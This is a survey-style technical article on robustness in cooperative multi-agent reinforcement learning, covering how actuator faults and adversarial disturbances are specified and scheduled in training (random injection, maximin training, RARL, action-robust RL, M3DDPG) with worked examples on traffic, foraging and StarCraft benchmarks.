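# Fault injection and adversarial training for robust cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

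## Why one faulty agent can break a trained team

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent may be a car, a robot, one part of a robot hand or a unit in a video game. All agents receive the same reward, and training adjusts each agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions from what it observes) to maximize that reward.

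Standard training uses simulators that always carry out the action an agent chooses, but real machines sometimes don't. An actuator fault replaces an agent's intended action with a different one before it reaches the environment. For example, a car may accelerate when its controller orders it to brake. The agent with the fault is called the faulty agent, and its teammates, which still act by their own policies, are the healthy agents. Fault injection means causing such failures on purpose during training so that the healthy agents learn to cope with them. In adversarial training, an opponent chooses disturbances to hurt the team. Researchers turned to both methods because a team trained only without faults can collapse when a single member fails.

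### The task and the usual way of training

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets it out, it consists of a set of $n$ agents, a set of states $s$, a set of actions for each agent, a rule $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ for how likely each next state is, a shared reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, and a rule for what each agent gets to observe. At every step each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from what it has observed locally. Together these form the joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, which moves the state and earns the team one reward. The team's objective is the expected discounted return

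$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the joint policy and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

No agent can see the state, so each chooses its actions using a policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$ that depends only on its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally therefore takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, so every practical method approximates.

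Most methods also use centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant paradigm for cooperative tasks. The training program may use the full state and every agent's actions, while each deployed agent acts on local information alone. Four algorithms of this kind appear repeatedly in research on faults.

Value decomposition networks (VDN) learn a value function $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for each agent, trained so that the sum of these functions approximates the value of the joint action. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own function.

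QMIX replaces the sum of the agents' values with a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so the team's estimated value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore still pick the action it values most on its own, and these choices maximise the estimated team value.

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a critic and one actor per agent. The critic estimates the joint value from all agents' information and actions. Each actor outputs one continuous action, such as a force, and training shifts that output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

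MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) also has a central critic, but its actors output probabilities over actions. Training makes an action more likely when it led to a higher return than the critic's estimate, and limits each update so the policy cannot change much at once.

### Four cars at a junction

*ACCNet* (2017) gives a small example of what such training produces. Four cars meet at a four-way junction. Each car has its own location and direction, cannot see the others, and exchanges learned messages with them. The penalty for a collision is 10 points, and each car loses $0.01\tau$ points at every step, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since it arrived. In one learned solution, the cars from the left and the right always brake, which makes space for the other two.

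That experiment had no faults, but the effect of one is easy to work out. Suppose a trip takes about ten steps, so that waiting one extra step loses about 0.1 points. Let $q$ be the probability that the left car fails to brake and runs through the junction. The car coming from above loses $10q$ points on average if it drives on and 0.1 if it waits a step, so driving on is better whenever $q$ is below 1%. Once the convention has settled, $q$ is practically zero during training, so the car is trained to drive on without hesitation. If the left car then stops responding to its controller, it moves even though its policy still outputs "brake", and the decision that was correct in training loses 10 points.

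The messages may make the problem worse. The left car computes its message from its own information, but the fault occurs later, between the chosen action and the wheels. So the car can still send the message of a car that is about to stop.

### Where the fragility comes from

The same thing happens inside the learning rules. To learn what a joint action is worth, QMIX compares its current estimate with a target,

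$$y=r+\gamma\,Q(\mathbf{h}',s',\tilde{\mathbf{a}}'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, the primes mark the next step, and $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}'$ is the joint action in which every agent takes its own highest-valued action. The trouble sits in $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}'$. The target credits the present action with a future in which every teammate makes its best learned move. If agent $j$ fails, some other action takes the place of $\tilde{a}'_j$, and nothing in $y$ allows for the difference. The critics in MADDPG and MAPPO track the agents' current policies instead of their best moves, which comes to much the same. A central critic, Amato stresses, estimates the value of the current set of decentralised policies. Replace one of those policies and the estimates describe a team that no longer exists.

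Training does expose agents to some fault-like behaviour, because learners try random actions in order to explore. There is some evidence that this makes them more robust. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, quadrotors, traffic signals and power grids. MADDPG withstood disturbed actions better than MAPPO did. They attribute this to exploration noise, which MADDPG adds to actions until the end of training, while MAPPO's policies grow more deterministic as they converge. The explanation is plausible, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways, and a little noise on every action is only limited preparation for a teammate that has lost control completely.

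The damage then compounds because the fault puts the team in a state it rarely encountered in training. A well-trained, fault-free team almost never has two cars inside the junction at once, so the healthy cars have had little practice at getting out of that situation. Their networks still output an action, but training has done little to correct it. Li and colleagues describe policies that perform reliably under continuous disturbance but fail when an episode starts from a disturbed state, often because they saw few such states in training.

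Even a policy capable of the right response must choose when to use it, and local observations may not be enough to decide. A stationary car may be giving way or may have broken down, and a car with a narrow view sees the same thing in both cases, though it should act differently. Li and colleagues use the term state aliasing for a policy's failure to distinguish similar observation histories that call for different responses. Memory helps, since a car that has stood still for twenty steps is more likely to have broken down than one that has just stopped. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. But memory only helps if training gives the agent a reason to track how long a car has been stopped, and fault-free training doesn't.

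The harm a fault does depends heavily on where it happens. In the junction task in *TarMAC* (2018), the trained cars brake mostly close to the junction or right before it, where collisions are most likely. A brake failure there can cause a crash, while one on an empty stretch of road may do no harm. Team size also matters. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), who introduce the fault-injection method MARTA in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, point out that small teams have little redundancy, so each failure removes a larger part of what the team can do.

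Li and colleagues found that teams with higher returns in undisturbed conditions also did better under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew more severe. They also could not infer a team's tolerance for one badly disturbed agent from its tolerance for slight noise on all of its agents. They tested only MADDPG, MAPPO and a relative of MAPPO, so their findings may not apply to QMIX or VDN. Still, an agent that has lost control of its actions is a severe disturbance to a single member, and good ordinary performance is least informative about robustness to disturbances of that kind.

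### An early demonstration

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of how much one faulty agent can harm a team in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They attacked one Stalker in a QMIX team playing the StarCraft II map 2s3z, where the team has two Stalkers (ranged units) and three Zealots (melee units). The attacker first trains its own policy, by reinforcement learning, to find the action that would hurt the team most if the victim took it. It then makes small changes to the victim's observations that cause the victim's network to choose that action. The other four units keep playing as they were trained.

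When an attack made one of the team's five units misbehave, the team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to zero.

The experiment covers one map and one algorithm, and the attackers chose the victim in advance. The second step also requires access to the victim's network parameters, which a real attacker may not have. An actuator fault doesn't require this access because it changes the action directly. The team also had no training against such attacks or faults.

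The 9.4 result is old and no longer represents the state of the art in attack or defence. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the test to MAPPO and to disturbed rewards and actions. It found both QMIX and MAPPO weak, though QMIX still won occasionally on one map under disturbed actions. The original setup is still a standard test. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also targets one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z, and reports larger reward losses than earlier attacks achieve.

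*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains StarCraft teams under attacks that disrupt coordination between groups of agents, and in one test disables a single agent so that it stands still. On a map with eight marines, the weakened survivors fall back while a healthier one holds the front. By step 20 they are concentrating fire on one target, and they go on to win. On another map the disabled unit is the medivac, the team's only source of healing, and the rest again regroup and win. These are individual battles picked out for analysis, so they don't give a success rate. But they show that a team can lose a member and still win on these maps, which suggests that much of the fragility comes from the training.

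### Training for the worst case

The oldest remedy came into reinforcement learning from control theory: give the learner an opponent and train for the worst that the opponent can do. Suppose an opponent with policy $\sigma$ may replace some of the team's actions, and write $J(\pi,\sigma)$ for the return the team then earns. Maximin training looks for the team policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\;J(\pi,\sigma),$$

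where $\Sigma$ is the set of opponents that the designer allows. The formula reads from the inside out. For each candidate team policy, find the opponent that hurts it most, and take the return that is left as the policy's score. Then choose the policy with the best score. That score is a guaranteed floor, since no opponent in $\Sigma$ can push the return any lower.

Searching all policies is infeasible in practice, so training repeatedly updates the opponent to lower the team's return and the team to raise it. If the opponent misses an effective attack, the team never trains against it, and the team's return under that attack could fall below the minimum expected from training.

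Maximin also ignores how likely a fault is. In the junction example above, suppose the left car runs through the junction once in a thousand times. The average loss is 0.01 for driving on and 0.1 for waiting, so a car that minimizes average loss should drive on. Under maximin, the car compares the worst-case losses, 10 and 0.1, and always waits. Mguni and colleagues similarly argue that agents become too cautious when the opponent is active at every step of adversarial training. A different choice of $\Sigma$ can reduce this caution, for instance by penalizing the opponent for each fault or limiting the number of faults.

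### The benchmarks

Most comparisons between fault schedules (the rules for when a fault occurs and which agent it affects) use simulated tasks from four families.

- Traffic Junction: cars on a grid follow fixed routes through one or more junctions and choose at each step between gas and brake, usually seeing only the 3×3 cells around them.
- Level-Based Foraging: agents and food items have numerical levels, and agents can collect an item only if those standing next to it and trying to collect it have levels that add up to at least the item's own.
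- SimpleTag: several pursuers move in continuous space and have to coordinate to catch an evader.
- StarCraft micromanagement: each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent, on maps such as 3m (three marines), 8m (eight marines) and 2s3z, in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) or its successor SMACv2.

The effect of one faulty agent depends on the environment. In foraging, the healthy agents cannot collect an item if their combined levels fall short of the item's level, however skilled they are. In StarCraft, the survivors can often still win with fewer units. In the original version of Traffic Junction, from *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), a collision carries a 10-point penalty but otherwise has no effect on the simulation. A team's score there measures how well it avoids crashes, but gives little indication of whether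 it could recover from one.

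## Specifying the fault: who fails, how, how often and for how long

Before training starts, a designer must decide which agents can fail, what a failed agent does, how often failures happen and how long they last. The healthy agents learn to cope with the faults these settings produce, and settings that sound alike can produce very different faults. For example, a car with faults in 10% of its time steps may miss an occasional command on every trip, or lose its brakes for half of one trip in five.

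### The action override

Suppose agent $i$ fails. Its policy still picks an action $a_i$, but the simulator discards that action and draws a fault action $f_i$ from a fault policy $\sigma_i$, the rule that produces the faulty agent's actions. In the formulation of Mguni and colleagues, the environment then receives

$$\mathbf{a}^{\text{exec}}=(f_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}),\qquad f_i\sim\sigma_i,\quad \mathbf{a}_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i},$$

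where $-i$ stands for every agent except $i$. The next state and the reward follow from $\mathbf{a}^{\text{exec}}$ through the same rules $T$ and $R$ as before. If the left car at the junction intends to brake and the fault action is gas, the environment gets gas from the left car and the intended actions from the other three.

The formula includes no signal to the healthy cars that a fault has occurred, so they can detect one only from their observations. The training program does have this information, and MARTA's training data include the executed joint action, so its value estimates reflect what the team actually did.

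In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024) specify a harsher failure, in which the failed agent can no longer move, communicate or perceive. Two teammates that relied on it to relay messages therefore lose contact with each other. But they also give the working agents more help, because each agent's input includes a communication status for every teammate, and "fault" is one of the possible values.

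The designer also chooses the candidates for $i$. Mguni and colleagues use some settings in which only one fixed agent can fail, others that draw a new candidate at every step, and harder ones in which any agent can fail and several may fail at once. The fixed agent is the easiest case, and perhaps too easy, because if the same car fails in training and in testing, its teammates can do well by never relying on it. That strategy doesn't help when a different car fails.

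A team may be able to handle a total loss of control better than a lone machine can. *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* (2023) treats the complete loss of an actuator on a robot arm as a fault that no control strategy can handle, and points to repair or a spare actuator instead. In a cooperative task, the healthy agents can sometimes fill in for the failed one, as a spare actuator would.

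### What the faulty agent does

In the table, $m$ is the number of actions the agent can choose from.

| Fault policy | Fault action | Nearest real failure |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Zero, or whichever action counts as doing nothing | Power loss, missing control signal |
| Stuck | The same action at every step | Jammed valve or control surface |
| Uniformly random | Each action with probability $1/m$ | Corrupted commands, loosely |
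| Softmax worst-case | More harmful actions are more likely | None in particular |
| Learned worst-case | Whatever a trained opponent picks | A hijacked controller |

Control engineers define the first two exactly. Gallehdari, Meskin and Khorasani (2015), in *An $H_{\infty}$ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems*, work with a team of five underwater vehicles. They define an outage as a control input of zero from the moment of failure, and a stuck fault as an input frozen at its value at that moment.

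A robot or simulated agent may keep moving when its input is zero. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) distinguishes a locked joint, for instance one with broken gears, from a joint without power, which swings freely under load. A simulated agent whose action is a force will coast when the force is zero. In Traffic Junction, the designer has to decide whether gas or brake counts as doing nothing.

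With a frozen input, the harm depends on when the fault starts. A car that fails while driving keeps applying the gas and may run into the junction, whereas one that fails while waiting blocks its lane. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes this dependence for aircraft by giving each aileron or rudder a flag for whether it is stuck and a separate stuck position anywhere between its limits. Training can then cover positions that the controller would seldom command.

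Uniformly random faults change an agent's action less often than the fault rate implies, because some draws match the intended action. Traffic Junction has two actions, so half of random faults change nothing, and a 10% fault rate alters the action on only 5% of steps. Mguni and colleagues call this policy of choosing actions at random a noise baseline.

For the worst case they use a softmax over negative values, which in its standard form is

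$$\sigma_i(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{-Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the team's expected return if agent $i$ takes action $a$ now and everyone acts optimally afterwards. The worse an action is for the team, the more likely the faulty agent is to take it. At the junction, driving into another car loses 10 points and waiting a step loses about 0.1, so the faulty car drives on with probability $1/(1+e^{-9.9})$, or 99.995%. On an empty road the two actions might differ by only 0.1. The car then chooses almost at random, picking the worse action with probability 52.5%.

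These probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards, though. Dividing every reward by 100 makes the car at the junction drive on only about 52.5% of the time, even though the task is otherwise the same. Dividing the values by an adjustable constant inside the softmax would correct for this. Without this correction, "worst-case" can mean different things on two benchmarks.

The softmax also ignores later faults, since $Q^*$ assumes that everything works again from the next step on. Three cells before the junction, gas and brake have nearly the same value because a working car could still stop in time. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning to lower the team's return can learn that arriving at the wrong moment sets up a crash two steps later. Li and colleagues include random actions, the greedy worst case and the learned worst case among their action disturbances. The learned version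 takes more work because the opponent must also be trained, and an attack that beat an earlier version of the team may fail against the current one.

Neither worst case is a realistic model of most breakdowns. Mguni and colleagues describe actuator faults as often non-strategic, and when a valve sticks doesn't depend on how much damage it would do. Training on worst-case faults is still useful because a random fault policy might take a very long time to produce the one action that causes a crash.

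### Partial faults

Many real failures are partial. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) notes that a propeller may lose thrust gradually as marine growth builds up, or a valve may jam partly open. Yet *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) reports that learned fault-tolerant controllers for robots often work with on/off faults or a few predefined failure modes.

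The usual way to specify a partial fault is a mixture that puts weight $\epsilon$ on the fault policy and the rest on the intended one:

$$\pi_i^{\epsilon}=\epsilon\,\sigma_i+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_i.$$

Li and colleagues set the fault action's weight $\epsilon$ to 0.1 when they disturb all agents and to 0.2 when they disturb one. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two ways to carry out such a mixture for a single agent. In the first, the agent executes the fault action $f_i$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its own action $a_i$ otherwise, which they compare to a sudden push. In the second, the agent executes the blend $(1-\epsilon)a_i+\epsilon f_i$ at every step, which they compare to a constant interfering force.

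A vehicle's throttle might run from $-1$ (full reverse) to $+1$ (full forward), with an intended action of $+1$, a fault action of $-1$ and $\epsilon=0.2$. The probability version commands full reverse on one step in five on average, while the blend commands 0.6 forward on every step. The average command is the same, but only the probability version ever commands reverse. Blending also requires continuous actions, since there is no midpoint between attacking one unit and attacking another.

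The choice also affects what kind of policy the agent needs. Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal against the worst opponent in the probability version, while in the blend the agent may have to randomize. Intuitively, the opponent's action in the probability version either replaces the agent's or has no effect, so predicting the agent's current action doesn't help the opponent. In the blend, the result depends on the combination of both actions, so the opponent can more easily push a predictable agent into a bad result.

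Control theory mostly models a fault as a blend of the command and a fault value. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025), on heavy wheeled robots, models the signal that reaches a valve as $(1-\epsilon)$ times the command plus $\epsilon$ times a fault value. The valve is healthy when $\epsilon=0$. When $\epsilon=1$, it receives no signal if the fault value is zero and is stuck otherwise. When $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1 and the fault value is zero, the actuator is weakened, a fault called loss of effectiveness. *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (2021), a survey that sorts vehicle actuator failures into nine categories, likewise finds that scaling a command and adding a term can describe a wide range of them.

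A bounded perturbation disturbs an action much less than an override does. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a disturbance no larger than a fixed limit to each component of the action. With a limit of 0.2 on the throttle above, the disturbance can weaken an order for full reverse only from $-1$ to $-0.8$.

A fault specification also needs a distribution over severity. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains legged robots to keep walking and handling objects with a weak leg, multiplies the torque of each affected joint by a factor between 0 and 1. Drawing that factor uniformly produced too few near-total failures, so *FT-WBC* raises their share from zero to 30% over the course of training.

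### How often and for how long

In the simplest schedule, each step independently has probability $p$ of having one faulty agent, and otherwise has none. Mguni and colleagues use values of $p$ between 0.1 and 0.6 in their main experiments. With $p=0.1$, a 40-step episode has 4 faulty steps on average, and only $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%, of such episodes have none.

A schedule that makes each step faulty independently with probability 0.1 almost never produces a lasting outage. The probability that five given consecutive steps are all faulty is $0.1^5=0.00001$. If the schedule also redraws the faulty agent each time from a team of four, the probability that one particular agent is out for all five steps is $0.025^5$, about one in a hundred million.

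Raising $p$ is a poor way to make faults last longer, because with independent draws it also makes more steps faulty. An unbroken run of faulty steps lasts $1/(1-p)$ steps on average, which is 1.1 at $p=0.1$ and 2.5 at $p=0.6$. An average run of 20 steps would need $p=0.95$, and the team would then hardly ever practise with all its members working. Independent draws best fit transient faults, such as those caused by electromagnetic interference, the example given in *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016).

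Letting faults persist separates the two. Once an agent has failed it stays failed, and after each faulty step the fault ends with termination probability $q$. Its duration $D$ then follows

$$P(D\ge k)=(1-q)^{k-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{1}{q}.$$

MARTA's pseudocode contains a rule of this kind. It reuses the letter $p$ for the termination probability, so a high $p$ means frequent faults in the experiments but short faults in the pseudocode. Mguni and colleagues list five tuning values, from 0.5 to 0.95, for a "probability of terminating option", which appears to be the same quantity. Those values give average durations of about one to two steps, and even at 0.5 only 6% of faults last five steps or more. An outage can last longer if the Switcher, the part of MARTA that chooses the faults, picks the same agent again as soon as a fault ends.

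An average outage of 20 steps needs $q=0.05$. To keep 10% of steps faulty in the long run, a fault must start with a probability of about 0.0056 on each healthy step, and roughly 80% of 40-step episodes that begin healthy will contain no fault. The long-run share of faulty steps is the same as with independent draws at $p=0.1$, but here it comes from a few long outages. A loose connection that fails and recovers repeatedly behaves like this. *Fault Tolerant Real Time Systems* (2010) models such intermittent faults similarly, as a cycle between an active and a benign state with a rate for switching in each direction.

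The remaining option is to fix the fault for the whole episode, as *FT-WBC* does with its weakened legs. This suits permanent damage, such as a worn-out component, and can also represent a hostile teammate. The healthy agents get plenty of practice working with a missing member, but they never experience the moment of failure. Gallehdari and colleagues, by contrast, assume that every vehicle works at the start, reasoning that nobody begins a mission with a broken one.

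Shi and colleagues therefore start the fault at a random time and on a random agent. They note that the stored training data then fill up with similar steps from before the fault, while the steps after it are far more varied, so uniform sampling devotes much of the training to behaviour the team has already learned.

None of these schedules describes gradual decline. The 2023 work on robot arms gives each fault a rate of development, which is low for faults that build up slowly. A designer could imitate this by raising $\epsilon$ over an episode.

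### Sensor faults and hardware glitches

A sensor fault corrupts what an agent observes, but the agent still acts by its own policy. It can therefore only take actions that the policy would choose for some input, whereas an override can force any action. Mguni and colleagues describe their random fault policy as a model of actuator or sensor failures, but it fits sensor failures poorly, because a car with a faulty camera still responds sensibly to the scene the camera wrongly shows.

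*Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trains the policies of connected cars merging onto a highway alongside a "fault injection agent" that disturbs the cars' observations. The policies perform about as well under these faults as in fault-free conditions. This is encouraging for sensor faults, but the result may not hold for actuator faults. For instance, MADDPG outperformed MAPPO under disturbed actions, but MAPPO did better when Li and colleagues disturbed observations instead.

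Hardware engineers use "fault injection" to mean introducing errors inside the computer itself. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) studies memory bits that stick permanently at 0 or 1 and bits that flip temporarily. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) deliberately cause errors by briefly disturbing the power supply or clock signal of a chip that runs a learning algorithm.

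If such a glitch changes the chosen action after training, teammates see the same thing as under an override. During training, it can also corrupt the learning computation, which an override never does. In a simulated traffic-light controller, one injected infinite value damaged less than 4% of the table of learned values but made vehicles' accumulated waiting time 148 times longer. Slooff and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps three copies of the table and takes a majority vote. It corrects an error in one copy but can't correct a false reward that all three receive.

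## Random injection and always-on adversaries

A fault specification defines what a failed agent does, but training also needs a schedule for the faults. The two simplest schedules are random injection, which picks the time and the agent at random, and always-on adversarial training, in which an opponent disturbs actions at every step. With random injection, most faults can occur at moments when they do little harm, while constant disturbance can teach a team to avoid cooperation altogether.

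### Random injection

Random injection changes only the simulator, so any standard algorithm can train on top of it. With $N$ agents and a fault rate of $p$ per step, the loop is:

1. Each agent chooses an action from its own observations.
2. With probability $p$, the simulator picks one agent at random and replaces its action with one from the fault policy.
3. The environment carries out the joint action and returns the next state and the reward.
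4. The training program stores the executed joint action and updates the agents by its usual rule.

Each agent therefore fails on a given step with probability $p/N$. Mguni and colleagues replaced MARTA's learned Switcher with this rule to test how much the learning contributes.

Random injection adds negligible computation because there is no opponent to train. If the designer knows the real fault rate and fault policy and trains with them, maximizing return in the simulator also maximizes average return in deployment. In principle, the team then becomes exactly as cautious as the real fault rate justifies.

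*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2022) studies how to set the crash rate, which is the probability that each agent crashes. Agents crash independently at the start of an episode and stay crashed until the end. With eight agents and a crash rate of 0.1, about 43% of episodes have no crash, 38% have one and 19% have two or more. Episodes with many crashes may be too hard to learn from, so the researchers redraw the set of crashed agents whenever its size exceeds the number of agents times the crash rate. In this example the limit is 0.8, which is presumably rounded up to one, since otherwise no agent could ever crash.

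They compared a fixed crash rate, a rate that rises steadily from zero, and a rate that responds to the team's performance. The last of these follows

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[e_k\ge\beta]-p_k\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the crash rate in episode $k$, $e_k$ is the team's performance and $\beta$ is a threshold. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the team reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\eta=0.01$ and a current rate of 0.1, a good result raises the rate to 0.109 and a bad one lowers it to 0.099. So the rate climbs quickly while the team copes and retreats slowly when it doesn't.

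On StarCraft maps with test crash rates of up to 0.1, the adaptive rate gave steadier performance than the other two. Every method trained for two million steps, so the advantage didn't come from longer training. Tuning may explain part of it, though, because Zhao and colleagues tried 16 combinations of $\beta$ and $\eta$ for the adaptive version and kept the best.

In their simplest experiment, random injection is clearly enough. Two agents on a 10×10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons, and each sees only its own location. A QMIX team trained without crashes sends each agent to the nearer button. If one agent crashes, the other touches its own button and then wanders about. After training with crashes, the survivor carries on to the second button. It can't tell whether its partner has crashed, but it doesn't need to, because the episode ends as soon as the team has touched both buttons.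 If the episode is still running, walking to the other button is sensible either way. This fallback doesn't hurt the team when both agents work, and the survivor gets plenty of practice at it because a crash lasts the whole episode.

Brief faults at critical moments are much harder to cover. Suppose a team has four agents, each step has a fault with probability $p=0.1$, and one particular agent needs two steps to make a dangerous crossing. That agent fails on a given step with probability 0.025, so the share of episodes in which it fails during the crossing is

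$$1-(1-0.025)^2\approx 4.9\%.$$

In 40-step episodes, only one fault in 80 hits this agent during its crossing. Most of the others teach the team little about it.

Whether 4.9% is enough depends on what the team must learn. Two million steps make 50,000 episodes of this length, and about 2,500 of them would include the failure, which is a fair amount of practice for a simple response such as waiting one more step. But if an accident happens only when the agent fails on both steps, the probability falls to $0.025^2$, or one episode in 1,600, and the same training run would contain about 31 examples. Raising $p$ to 0.4 would produce 16 times as many, but the team would have a faulty member on 40% of its steps.

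Random injection is therefore a good first choice when faults last long, when they do harm in most states, or when the right response is easy to find. It works poorly when the harm depends on events that coincide only briefly.

### Adversaries from robot control

Training against an always-on adversary began with single robots. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) trained simulated robots to walk, hop and swim while an opponent pushed them at every step. The opponent's reward is the negative of the robot's. The robot and the opponent take turns learning, each for some iterations while the other's policy stays fixed. The opponent has to keep learning because a robot facing a fixed opponent could adapt to that opponent's particular pushes.

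An opponent that acts at every step can still adapt its action to the state. In a cart-pole balancing task, one such opponent learned to push a tilted pole further over. When the pole was upright but the cart was moving fast, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

In these experiments, constant attack during training didn't generally hurt performance in tests without disturbances. The best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, against 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 against 5,418 on a walking robot. It was slightly worse at hopping and swimming, and the two methods tied at balancing a pole. But Pinto and colleagues limited the opponent's forces, and they warn that very strong forces make learning unstable. A strong enough opponent can always prevent success,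 so the robot has nothing to learn.

These forces were meant to cover errors in the simulator. A robot that is heavier than its simulated version, or that walks on a more slippery floor, experiences something like a constant extra force. An always-on opponent is a natural model of such errors, and the trained robots did cope better with changed mass and friction. It is a less obvious model of rare faults, such as a motor that fails once a week.

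Tessler and colleagues had the opponent interfere with the robot's own actions instead of applying external forces. Of the two versions described above, only the blend is strictly always on. In the probability version, the opponent takes over only with probability $\epsilon$, so a worst-case fault policy acts at random times.

The designer has only one number to choose, which is a practical advantage over methods that need a list of possible disturbances. For the probability version on a hopping robot, values of $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. On most tasks, both versions beat ordinary training even without disturbances. On the pole-balancing task, however, the probability version did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the opponent was strong enough to make balancing impossible. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found the probability version lacking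 in robustness in some of its own tests, though the paper proposes a competing method.

Even with a well-chosen limit, training may not find the worst-case opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the maximin solution is typically hard to find when neural networks represent both sides. In the probability version, Tessler and colleagues got worse results when they gave the opponent more updates than the robot, although theory suggests that it shouldn't matter which side learns faster.

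### M3DDPG: every other agent as an opponent

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, brought the always-on adversary to multi-agent learning. Their method, M3DDPG, builds on MADDPG, whose central critics can estimate what agent $i$ would earn if the others acted differently. M3DDPG trains each agent to do well when all the others do their worst:

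$$\max_{\theta_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\min_{a_{j\ne i}}Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)\Big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

Here $\mu_i$ is agent $i$'s policy, $\theta_i$ its adjustable parameters and $o_i$ its observation. The critic learns from a target that makes the same assumption about the next step:

$$y=r_i+\gamma\min_{a'_{j\ne i}}Q_i(s',a'_1,\dots,a'_N)\Big|_{a'_i=\mu_i(o'_i)}.$$

QMIX's target assumes that every teammate will make its best move next. This one assumes that every other agent will make its worst.

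Finding the exact minimum is intractable, because the actions are continuous and the critic is a neural network. M3DDPG instead starts from the actions the other agents would normally take and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest:

$$a_j^{*}=a_j-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{a_j}Q_i}{\lVert\nabla_{a_j}Q_i\rVert}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{a_j}Q_i$ points towards higher value, so subtracting it lowers the value. Dividing the gradient by its length makes the size of the change exactly $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0$ the method is ordinary MADDPG. The approximation needs only one extra gradient computation, but it works only for continuous actions.

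Suppose two robots push a load and the partner normally pushes with force 0.8. The critic's estimated return is 10 at that force, 9.5 at 0.7, and 0 below 0.3, where the load slips. With $\alpha=0.1$, M3DDPG trains against a push of 0.7 and a return of 9.5, whereas a dead motor would give a push of 0 and a return of 0. *ROMAX* (2021) makes the general point that one gradient step finds only a locally bad action, so the resulting value is an upper bound on the true minimum. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that their agents may still do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

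M3DDPG also uses these bad actions only in its learning updates and never carries them out in the simulator, where the agents act by their own policies plus exploration noise. The team therefore gets no practice in the states that follow a real failure. Tessler and colleagues suggest when this matters with an experiment that trained robots with the adversarial update but without letting the opponent act. The update alone produced most of the benefit for the blend, but the probability version also needed the opponent's actions. M3DDPG's small shifts resemble the blend, so the omission may do little harm against small errors. It may matter more for a complete override, which is closer to the probability version.

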